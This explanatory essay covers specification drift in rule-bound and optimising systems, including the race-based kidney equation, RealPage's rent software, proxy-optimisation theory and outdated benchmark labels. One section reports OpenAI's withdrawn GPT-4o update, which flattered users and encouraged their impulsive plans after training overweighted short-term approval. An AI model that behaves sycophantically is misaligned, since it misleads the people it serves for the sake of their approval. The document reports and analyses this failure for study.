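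The multiplier mattered most near the threshold. If the 2009 equation gives a Black patient an unadjusted estimate of 19, the laboratory reports 19 × 1.159 ≈ 22, and waiting time does not start until the unadjusted estimate has fallen to 20 / 1.159 ≈ 17.3. Mohottige and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,658 Black patients which found that they would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

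Doctors and trainees challenged the adjustment. Titus (2021), a journalist writing for pathologists, reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped it in 2017 and was probably the first hospital to do so. Two professional societies set up a task force in 2020, and in September 2021 it recommended a new equation without race. OPTN had until then let hospitals choose their own formula, with a few exceptions. Its board prohibited race-based formulas for transplant purposes from 27 July 2022 (OPTN, 2022), five years after the Boston hospital's decision and 23 years after the first of the two equations.

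OPTN changed the definition of GFR but kept the threshold at 20, much as the court in the scheduler example changed what counted as "working time" without changing the ten-hour limit.

The new definition applied only to future calculations. Patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula kept the late date, and the list still ranked them by it. OPTN therefore adopted a second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, which gave hospitals a year to search their records and backdate the waiting times of affected Black patients. Poff explains that the committees behind the policy first proposed making this work voluntary because they expected hospitals to object to it. The public comments overwhelmingly favoured making it compulsory.

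To correct a date, a hospital had to find an old laboratory result that was above 20 with the multiplier and no higher than 20 without it. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 6,103 completed corrections after six months, when only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had confirmed that they were finished. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received corrections, according to HealthDay's (2026) report on a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The median correction was 1.7 years, and the corrections totalled 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026) adds that 7,484 of these patients received a kidney during the study period.

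The study also found that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change among other candidates. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, another event in early 2023 could have contributed, but only if it affected Black candidates alone.

Many patients regained no waiting time. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to*, followed 274 Black patients whom the network had flagged for review at a large Chicago hospital. The hospital corrected the waiting times of 109 but could not find the necessary laboratory results for 104. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list, and nine had died.

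The multiplier itself was a case of drift only if it was once adequate. Mohottige and colleagues give good reasons to think it never was, since the biological explanation was weak from the beginning. If they are right, W was false in 1999 and the specification had an error that took two decades to correct.

The figures on accuracy complicate this. Titus reports how three versions of the equation did for Black participants in a validation study:

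| Version | Typical error in estimated GFR | Disease stage correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 63% |
| 2009 equation, multiplier removed | 7.1 too low | 59% |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 62% |

The new equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but it errs in the other direction, towards earlier treatment. It is also slightly worse for everyone else, placing 67 per cent in the correct stage compared with 69 per cent under the old equation. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a larger review, found that the race-based equations tended to overestimate GFR in Black patients, but that the errors varied widely between studies. So better measurement cannot be the whole reason for the change. Doctors had also come to reject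 race as a stand-in for biology, and to worry more about an error that delayed treatment for the group with the highest rate of kidney failure. Both are changes in the norm, so to that extent the multiplier did drift.

The stored waiting times are a clearer case. Under OPTN's earlier policy, a date based on the race-based formula was valid. After July 2022, it no longer reflected what the policy required for new patients, but the list's own rules kept it in use until a hospital submitted a correction. A team that repairs a specification therefore also has to look for old outputs that the system still uses as inputs.

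### Rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage and several large property managers. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the complaint alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and discouraged them from setting prices independently. The government argued that this broke the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which prohibits monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade.

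RealPage's specification is not public, but the software was fairly clearly meant to help each landlord earn more. The company evidently thought that landlords could legally use a shared pool of private data as long as each made the final decision. In a statement printed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage still describes its product as helping operators make "informed, independent decisions". The government thought that the shared data and the software's design made those decisions much less independent than they looked.

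The two sides announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive* (2025) notes that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, and that a judge still had to approve the terms. These go into unusual detail for a competition case. The software could no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, lists further limits:

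- RealPage may train its models only on lease data that are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not analyse any area smaller than a state.
- The software may not give identical recommendations to different owners in the same market.
- RealPage must redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competitors.

According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, the settlement also bars the software from accepting recommendations automatically unless a user turns that feature on. A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complies. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee continued.

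State legislatures also passed laws on pricing software. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices by pooling several owners' data. California amended its competition law to cover pricing algorithms that competitors share, with effect from January 2026.

This is a case of drift if RealPage was right that its software was lawful until the settlement and new state laws imposed fresh limits. If the Justice Department was right, the software violated the Sherman Act, which is more than a century old, from its first recommendation. In that case the specification was never adequate, and enforcement simply came later. The settlement ended the federal case against RealPage without a ruling, so the question remains open. RealPage welcomed the "clarity" the settlement had brought, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reads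 the terms as a guide to what enforcers will pursue next. Both responses suggest that not everyone had known where the legal limit was.

The state laws are easier to classify. A New York landlord who used pooled data in November 2025 may or may not have been breaking federal law, but in January 2026 the same practice broke a state law that had since come into force. If the practice was lawful in November, any software that continued it unchanged had drifted.

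The settlement also shows how a broad norm becomes a specification. It turns "do not restrain trade", which is hard to program, into rules such as "use no lease signed in the last 12 months", which takes one line of code. That rule adds a new domain assumption, that year-old data reveal too little to help landlords coordinate. This is plausible when rents move quickly. But if rents rise by a steady 2 per cent a year, a lease signed at $2,000 a year ago implies a rent of about $2,040 today, and the age limit hides almost nothing. The ban on analysing areas smaller than a state provides some protection because it blurs local prices, but the 12-month limit could still become outdated in the same way as the scheduler's ten hours.

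### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and by 29 April the company had announced it was withdrawing the update.

According to OpenAI's account of the episode, the model did well before the release in both *offline evaluations*, which score its answers to a prepared set of prompts, and *A/B tests*, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model, some of whom said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly name sycophancy as a problem.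 OpenAI released the model because the evaluation results and users' reactions were good.

The programmer Willison (2025) calls this the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI largely agrees, and now says that the testers had found "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics", because the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and the A/B tests lacked the right signals. An A/B test that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to detect that the model tries too hard to please them.

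OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The company withdrew the update and promised to change its training methods and widen its evaluations. Franzen reports that problems such as deception and unreliability can now block a release, and that OpenAI accepts that numbers alone are not always enough to judge a model.

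This was probably not specification drift, because nobody changed the norm in April 2025. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so people at the company already knew that they did not want it, but they had not required new versions to pass a test for it. The question used earlier to distinguish drift from specification gaming leads to the same conclusion, because flattery that encouraged a user's impulsive plan would have been no more acceptable a year before.

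OpenAI's evaluations may, however, have been adequate for earlier versions and become inadequate only when the training changed. The company's methods relied on a domain assumption, roughly that answers people approve of are good for them. This may have been close enough to the truth while other training signals kept flattery in check, and it may have failed once an update gave short-term approval more weight. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the earlier versions were not sycophantic, and OpenAI's long-standing concern about the problem suggests that they were to some degree.

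### What can four cases establish?

Cases like these can establish that the failure occurs. Ariane 5 shows that an assumption can hold for years and then fail when a system moves to a new setting. The waiting list shows that thousands of people can be affected even when every record complies with the rules in force when it was made. The cases can also show how people found out. The Ariane engineers learned from an explosion, OpenAI from its users and RealPage from a lawsuit. Doctors, some of them still in training, objected to the kidney equation.

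The successes of monitoring are mostly missing from the public record. If a company's own monitoring finds an outdated limit and an engineer corrects it the next day, there is no inquiry or newspaper report. The cases therefore can't show that automated checks never catch this kind of problem.

Quiet failures are missing too, because people are less likely to notice them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 systems have drifted, ten with dramatic results and 90 without, and that people notice nine of the dramatic cases and nine of the quiet ones. Half of the 18 known cases would be dramatic, although only a tenth of all the failures were. The known cases would also make drift look quicker to detect than it is, because a case that nobody has noticed yet has no detection time to include in the average.

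The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how common specification drift is. To estimate that, researchers would need to sample running systems without regard to complaints and compare each system's constraints with the norms now in force. None of the four cases involved a check like this across many systems. The kidney review came closest within a single system, because every transplant programme had to check every Black candidate on its list, whether or not anyone had complained. CU Anschutz reports that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. That figure is probably too low, because patients whose old laboratory results had disappeared counted as unaffected.

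## Why does optimisation make an outdated constraint more harmful?

An outdated limit does harm only when decisions fall between the old limit and the new one. An optimiser tends to choose such decisions because the cheapest plan often uses everything a limit allows.

Suppose a dispatcher made the delivery company's rosters by hand before the company bought its scheduler. The shifts she assigned were normally distributed, with a mean of eight hours and a standard deviation of one. The scheduler fills every shift to exactly ten hours, because each extra shift means paying for another van.

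| Rosters | Shifts over 10 hours | Shifts over 9 hours | Average excess over 9 hours, per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.3% | 16% | 5 minutes |
| Scheduler | 0% | 100% | 60 minutes |

While the limit was ten hours, the scheduler complied with it better than the dispatcher did. After the reform, the scheduler breaks the law about six times as often as the dispatcher would have, and its total time over the limit is twelve times as long. These ratios change slightly if both cover the same amount of work, because the scheduler's longer shifts mean it needs fewer of them. For 8,000 hours of deliveries, the dispatcher needs 1,000 shifts, of which 159 are now unlawful, and the scheduler needs 800, all of them unlawful.

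The dispatcher's shifts were mostly short because parcels rarely divide evenly and because she was used to sending people home after about eight hours. This left a margin that protected most drivers when the law changed, though she had not foreseen the change. The scheduler's objective only penalises this margin, so optimisation removes it.

Although optimisation makes each night of delay more harmful, it also makes the eventual correction quicker. If someone changes the limit from ten to nine, every shift is lawful the next night, whereas a dispatcher who heard about the new law would probably still plan a few long shifts.

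### Active constraints and shadow prices

In general, an optimiser chooses a decision *x* to maximise an objective f(*x*) subject to a constraint g(*x*) ≤ *b*. (Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.) Call the solution *x*\*. If the norm now requires a lower bound *b*′, the solution violates it by

max(0, g(*x*\*) − *b*′)

A constraint is *active* when the solution meets it exactly, so that g(*x*\*) = *b*. If the real limit then falls to *b*′, the solution violates it by the full change, *b* − *b*′. If the solution has at least *b* − *b*′ of slack, there is no violation. Suppose the vans may carry 1,000 kilograms and the heaviest load is 700. Lowering the limit to 900 makes no load unlawful, but lowering it to 600 puts the heaviest load over by 100.

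The formula also applies when a domain assumption, such as the one about the warehouse queue, fails, because that failure also lowers the correct bound on planned hours.

The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best achievable objective value would change if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Suppose the company has 900 hours of delivery work a night and each shift adds a fixed cost of £60. It needs either 90 ten-hour shifts, which add £5,400, or 100 nine-hour shifts, which add £6,000. In general, *b*-hour shifts add 54,000/*b* pounds, so at *b* = 10 the fixed cost falls at a rate of 54,000/10² = £540 per extra hour, which is the shadow price. This rate is exact only for small changes. Shortening shifts to nine hours would add £600, and lengthening them to eleven would save £491.

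A constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero, because loosening it would not improve the solution. For linear and other convex problems, standard solvers return the shadow prices, also called *dual variables*, along with the solution. Rosters involve whole numbers of drivers, which makes shadow prices less reliable, but an engineer can get the same information by solving the problem again with a slightly different limit.

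Shadow prices give the reviewer an easy way to decide which constraints to check first. A positive shadow price means the constraint is active, so if the norm has tightened at all, the system is already violating it by the full amount of the change. A high price also means the company saves a lot of money by leaving the limit where it is, so its managers have little reason to look for a stricter one. Since the prices come in different units, the reviewer should multiply each by a plausible change in the limit. At £540 an hour, a one-hour change in the shift limit is worth £540 a night. If a kilogram of van capacity were worth £2, a 100-kilogram change would be worth £200, so the reviewer should check the shift limit first.

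The ranking can still mislead, because a shadow price measures what the company would gain from relaxing a limit and does not measure how badly people are hurt when the limit is wrong. A limit with a shadow price of £5 a night may be what keeps a driver from falling asleep at the wheel. A shadow price of zero can also mislead. A shift limit with ten minutes of slack has a shadow price of zero, yet tightening it by an hour would put every shift 50 minutes over. The reviewer should therefore also check the slack, and repeat the exercise in December, when heavier loads may make the weight limit active.

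The most serious weakness is that only constraints someone has written down have shadow prices. When parliament adds a weekly limit of 48 hours, the scheduler has no constraint on weekly hours. A list of shadow prices would therefore show the daily limit at the top and omit the weekly limit, which the company is breaking.

### When the specification leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a specification omits. In the model, the state of the world *s* is a list of L attributes, such as profit or rest, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot changes the state step by step to increase a *proxy* utility function, which depends on only J of the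 attributes, where J < L.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

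Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a utility of 16. The optimiser might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has a utility of 20 and is the best possible state. Someone who judged the system at that point would have seen only improvement. But the proxy can still rise, and if no value can fall below zero, it reaches its maximum at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start.

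Optimising an incomplete proxy does not always end badly, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it does. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world in one direction for ever would eventually either exceed the resource limit or bring utility below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can be made arbitrarily harmful by lowering the floor of a missing attribute far enough. It holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses, as long as utility and resource use are sums of separate terms and the resources needed for an extra unit never shrink towards zero.

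The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent the conditions are. The scheduler illustrates the first doubt. It can shorten drivers' rest, but contracts, traffic and the drivers themselves would stop it long before rest reached zero. The paper's model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. If neither the objective nor the constraints include rest, and cutting rest saves money, a better optimiser will cut more of it.

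### Does updating the proxy help?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, these checks guarantee nothing. Before the first check, the robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

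They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from missing attributes only what it needs to improve the others. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses:

(∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then close to the current state any efficient gain in the proxy also increases utility, because the robot is trading things that matter less for things that matter more. These trades change the sensitivities. Suppose the delivery company can include only two of cost, punctuality and rest in its proxy. While drivers are well rested, it can leave rest out. As the scheduler uses up rest, each remaining hour matters more, and once utility is more sensitive to rest than to punctuality, the company should replace punctuality with rest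 in the proxy.

How often updates are needed depends on how fast the robot changes the state. If the state changes by less than ε a day and updates come every δ days, it moves less than εδ between updates, so the proxy must stay reliable over that distance. For example, if the scheduler can cut each driver's rest by at most five minutes a week, and rest can safely fall by 30 minutes, a monthly update is enough.

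These updates improve the outcome but may not reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a stricter procedure reaches it. At each update, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant. Over successive updates, resources move from the least sensitive attributes to the most sensitive until all the sensitivities are equal. Their common value is the shadow price of the resource limit.

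In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm when the lower limits on the things people value are high. Suppose people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, utility is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The set of good states within the resource limit is compact. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, people end up worse off. If it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, they end up slightly better off, because beauty cannot fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness.

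The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that squeezes the same sum into the range between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, and the proxy optimiser ends in the same place, but the set is no longer compact. Proxy failure can surely happen even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

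Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than today. It correctly holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It also seems to hold for the delivery company, since drivers now get some rest and no saving would make up for their getting none. The result concerns only the final state and does not predict how soon things start to get worse.

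Neth also criticises the updating procedure. To choose the right attributes, the company would have to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to utility, and if it could do that, it would hardly need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the procedure that reaches the best state, which also requires keeping unmeasured attributes constant, but a weaker objection to occasional updates. A company that can't measure fatigue every night may still be able to survey its drivers twice a year, which could be enough to learn that rest is now what they lack most.

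Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires only judging whether life is getting better or worse, but Neth grants that even this can be hard, because harm may appear late or have other causes. A legal limit mostly avoids this difficulty because parliament publishes it.

### Optimisers that track a changing constraint

Some optimisers adjust to new constraints without an engineer's help. In *constrained online convex optimisation*, a program makes a decision *x*ₜ in each round *t*, and only then receives that round's cost function fₜ and constraint gₜ(*x*) ≤ 0. "Convex" means, roughly, that the costs and constraints are bowl-shaped, so small downhill steps lead towards the best solution. For planned hours *p*, the scheduler's constraint function is *p* − 10 before the reform and *p* − 9 after it.

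Researchers judge such a program by two totals over T rounds:

- Regret: Σ fₜ(*x*ₜ) − Σ fₜ(*x*\*)
- Cumulative constraint violation: Σ max(0, gₜ(*x*ₜ))

Here *x*\* is the best single decision that satisfies the constraint in every round. If the only change is that the limit drops from ten hours to nine, *x*\* is to plan nine-hour shifts from the beginning. Regret therefore compares the company with one that plans nine-hour shifts even while ten-hour shifts are still allowed, which is an easy standard to meet before the reform.

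Such a cautious rival is chosen because no online method can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T against a rival that needs to satisfy the constraints only in total, with good rounds making up for bad ones. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a 2009 proof of this. Growth slower than T is the usual goal because it makes the average per round shrink towards zero.

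Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), achieve it with a simple method. The program keeps a running total of its violations. After each round it takes a small step that reduces the cost plus a penalty for violation, and the weight on the penalty grows exponentially with the running total. Let G be the steepest rate at which costs and constraints can change and D the greatest distance between two possible decisions. Then regret is at most 2GD(√T + 1) and violation at most

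4GD · ln(2(1 + 2T)) · √T

This holds even if an adversary chooses the constraints, as long as some decision satisfies all of them. But the constants matter for a scheduler that makes one plan a night. After a year, T is 365 and the bound is about 557 × GD. No decision can violate a constraint by more than GD, so the total cannot exceed 365 × GD anyway, and the bound tells us nothing new until the scheduler has run for about three years. Actual violations may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

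For problems with two decision variables, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, prove a much better bound of 4GD · T^(1/3), or about 29 × GD after a year. Their program takes a step to reduce the cost, then moves to the nearest decision that satisfies every constraint it has seen so far. If a single limit dropped from ten hours to nine, it would plan overlong shifts only on the first night. But because it keeps every old constraint, it would still plan nine-hour shifts if parliament later restored the ten-hour limit.

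Two other results suit a company that runs its scheduler indefinitely and hears about reforms in advance. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give bounds that hold after any number of rounds, so the company doesn't have to decide beforehand how long the system will run. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) lets the scheduler use predictions, with a bound on violation that depends on how wrong the predicted constraints are. Parliaments usually announce a new limit months before it applies, so these predictions could be nearly perfect.

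### Resetting an outdated dual variable

Many online methods keep a dual variable μ, a running estimate of the constraint's shadow price. It rises after a violation and falls when there is slack:

μₜ₊₁ = max(0, μₜ + βgₜ(*x*ₜ))

where β sets the speed of adjustment. After an abrupt change, μ still reflects the old constraint. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, propose a program that detects such changes and sets μ back to zero. After each round it calculates the largest difference between the newest constraint function and the previous one. If this is more than about three times the recent average, the program concludes that the constraint has switched and resets μ. Since it compares two functions that it already has, it is not looking for statistical signs of change in data.

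Liu and colleagues derive a violation bound proportional to √(KT) for K abrupt changes in T rounds. They tested the program on an artificial problem with 10,000 rounds and 20 periods in which the available budget fell by half. The program's total violation was 123, compared with 340 for a standard method with a fixed β, but its costs were 8 per cent higher. Without the reset, the program's violation rose by 38 per cent. On real data from an electricity transformer, to which they added eight artificial maintenance periods, violation fell by only 9 per cent.

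The theory is less well supported than the summary of results suggests, because the stated regret bound for gradually changing constraints omits a T^(3/4) term that appears in the proof.

It is also unclear whether resetting the price μ to zero suits a limit that has become stricter. Liu and colleagues justify the reset with the example of a network link that gains capacity, where an old, high price makes the system needlessly cautious. In the scheduler's case, the correct price rises from £540 an hour at the ten-hour limit to £667 at the nine-hour limit. The old price is too low, but zero is much further from the correct value, and μ can rise from zero only through further violations. In the artificial test, the budget returned to its normal level after each cut, so the 38 per cent figure combines the effects of tightening and loosening. For a new legal limit, keeping or raising the old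 price seems safer.

### The optimiser has to learn the new constraint

All these methods assume that the program learns the current constraint after each round. Liu and colleagues give regulatory changes as an example of an abrupt switch, but their program detects one only after someone supplies the new rule. They acknowledge that in many systems the constraint has to be sensed, and leave this to future work.

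Even a small loss of information makes a difference. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) studies a program that can measure its distance from the limit only with random errors. Moving a limit does not change the constraint's slope, since *p* − 10 and *p* − 9 both rise by one for each extra hour. A program can therefore use the slope to work out which way to move, but it needs the constraint's value, which is unreliable here, to know whether it has gone too far.

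Aggarwal compares two situations. In the first, the limit is fixed and the meter reads too high or too low at random. In the second, the meter is exact and the limit moves up and down by the same amount. The program gets the same readings in both, so it must behave the same way. If it stays well below the limit, it wastes money in the first, and if it goes up to the limit, it breaks the rule about half the time in the second. When the distribution of the errors is not fixed in advance, no method can keep both regret and total violation growing more slowly than T.

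The prospects are better if slack in one round can offset excess in another. Aggarwal measures this with *budget violation*, the largest total overspend over any consecutive rounds, and gives a method that keeps it to roughly √(T log T) even with noisy readings. Suppose a driver alternates between nine-hour and eleven-hour days when the limit is ten. The budget violation never exceeds one hour, but half of the days are over the limit. This measure would suit a rule about average hours but not a daily limit, because working fewer hours on one day does not make it lawful to exceed the limit on another.

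The delivery company's scheduler does not have even a noisy measurement of the constraint set by the new law. It can calculate only the constraint in its own code, *p* − 10, which equals zero for every shift it plans. None of these methods would respond to that value, because zero means the constraint is met exactly. Every night, the true violation grows by an hour per shift, and this continues until somebody changes the 10 in the code.

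## Why can a system pass its benchmarks while breaking the current norm?

The delivery company's scheduler passes its own check every night because the check contains the same ten-hour limit as the scheduler. Published tests of AI systems can miss an outdated specification for the same reason. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a method for scoring the answers, and a *gold label* is the answer scored as correct for a case. People usually write gold labels from a statute, policy or manual, and the system's designers often used the same one. When that document goes out of date, the system's answers and the gold labels are both wrong but still match.

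A *shared-source error* is a mistake that appears in both the system's answer and the label. A test cannot detect it, because a test detects mistakes only where the answer and the label differ.

### The arithmetic of a shared source

Suppose the company tests whether its shift classifier can tell which of 1,000 shifts would be lawful today. Clerks labelled the shifts when the limit was ten hours, and 20 of the shifts are longer than nine hours but no longer than ten. When the limit falls to nine hours, the correct label for those 20 changes from "lawful" to "unlawful", and the other 980 stay the same.

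Let *j* be the number of changed cases on which the classifier follows the new rule. If it labels every unchanged case correctly, it scores (1,000 − *j*)/1,000 on the old labels and (980 + *j*)/1,000 on the corrected ones.

| Classifier | Score on old labels | Score on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule (*j* = 0) | 100% | 98% |
| Half updated (*j* = 10) | 99% | 99% |
| Fully updated (*j* = 20) | 98% | 100% |

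Every step towards the current law lowers the score on the old test. If the company rejects any update that scores worse than the previous version, it will reject the update that corrects the classifier. A classifier that applies the old rule and makes 15 mistakes on the unchanged cases scores 98.5 per cent on the old test, higher than a fully updated classifier that makes no mistakes. A reported score of 98 per cent is also ambiguous, because it could come from a lawful classifier tested on old labels or an outdated one tested on new labels.

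*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on newer cancer guidelines and then tested on an older benchmark, MedGUIDE. The liver cancer guideline had changed little, and 92.2 per cent of MedGUIDE's questions about it still agreed with the latest version. The guideline for the most common type of lung cancer had changed drastically, and on those questions every updated model scored lower than the model it started from. An outdated benchmark would lower scores in this way, but retraining can also make a model forget things, and a lower score alone does not distinguish the two causes.

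A clearer case comes from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not damage the heart. Epstein, a general practitioner, took the gold label from a 2017 review, which gave ten years or until age 21. The national guideline had changed in 2020 to at least five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. The benchmark therefore marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight models right for giving the 2017 answer.

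The benchmark had an automated freshness check, which fetched each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. But a 2017 review does not change when a later guideline replaces it, so this kind of check can pass an outdated rule indefinitely. Epstein also asked the models every question a second time with the governing rule included, and for this question the rule was the 2017 text. A model that applied it faithfully would have given an outdated answer and been marked correct. Epstein has since corrected the label and withdrawn the 28 results obtained with the old text.

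Rechecking labels with the materials that produced them doesn't help either. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test how AI systems apply written policies. The faults they found were errors in the benchmarks rather than outdated norms, but they show how a check can repeat the error it is meant to catch. One benchmark, OpenExempt, covers which property a debtor can protect from creditors. Xiao and Cai reran the program that had produced some of its reference answers, and it reproduced them all, including some that conflicted with other answers in the benchmark.

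OpenExempt also gives some of these answers to models as solved steps in later questions. In a modified version of the task, Haiku 5.5 got 50 of 69 cases right with the published steps and all 69 without them. In another benchmark, WorkArena++, an agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart, but the checking program allowed gaps of up to 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap.

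### How quickly do gold labels go out of date?

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge published between 2017 and 2023. They picked out questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the correct answers as of July 2025. Across the five benchmarks, between 24 and 64 per cent of the gold labels for these questions no longer matched the answers from the search. One benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, although it is now India.

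They then tested eight language models and counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the label was old. This happened on 8 to 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Outdated reading passages made the problem worse. BoolQ provides a passage with each of its yes/no questions. Without the passages, the model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the old labels, but with them it agreed with the old labels more often, by 12 percentage points.

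Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer models suffer more from outdated labels because they know more recent facts. Their figures only partly support this. Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, lost fewer marks to outdated labels on all five benchmarks than Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023. Llama 3.2 3B is also smaller, so size may matter as much as release date.

The study itself may also contain a shared-source error. The two models with the highest average rates of unfair marking had helped to find the "current" answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided whether to keep searching. If GPT-4o-mini had learned a wrong answer and misread the search results as supporting it, its later answer would match the reference without being up to date.

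The 64 per cent figure for BoolQ is hard to accept as it stands, since even a coin flip would match a yes/no label half the time. Some of the retrieved answers were probably wrong or not a plain yes or no. Human reviewers judged that about 90 per cent of a sample of retrieved answers reflected the evidence found. The lower figures are more believable, but they apply only to questions whose answers can change, not to whole benchmarks. The study also left out large models and reasoning models, and it concerns facts, so it does not measure how fast norms change.

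Law allows a more direct measurement because statutes are dated. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts or groups of courts against the statute book of September 2026. Of these decisions, 50.7 per cent cite at least one section that has changed since the decision. The share is 67 per cent in the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23 per cent in a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. Half of the cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years.

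These figures overstate how many answers would change, because one amended section is enough for a decision to be counted, and the amendment may be irrelevant to the outcome. They still suggest that anyone who builds a test from court decisions should expect the law to change while the test is in use.

Few legal benchmarks could detect a system that breaks the current norm. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions. Statutes appear in the gold answers of 44, at least in part, but only ten give a date for every item and nine record which version of the statute an answer relies on. None grades a model on whether it used the right version. The audit did not measure how many of the benchmarks' answers are wrong.

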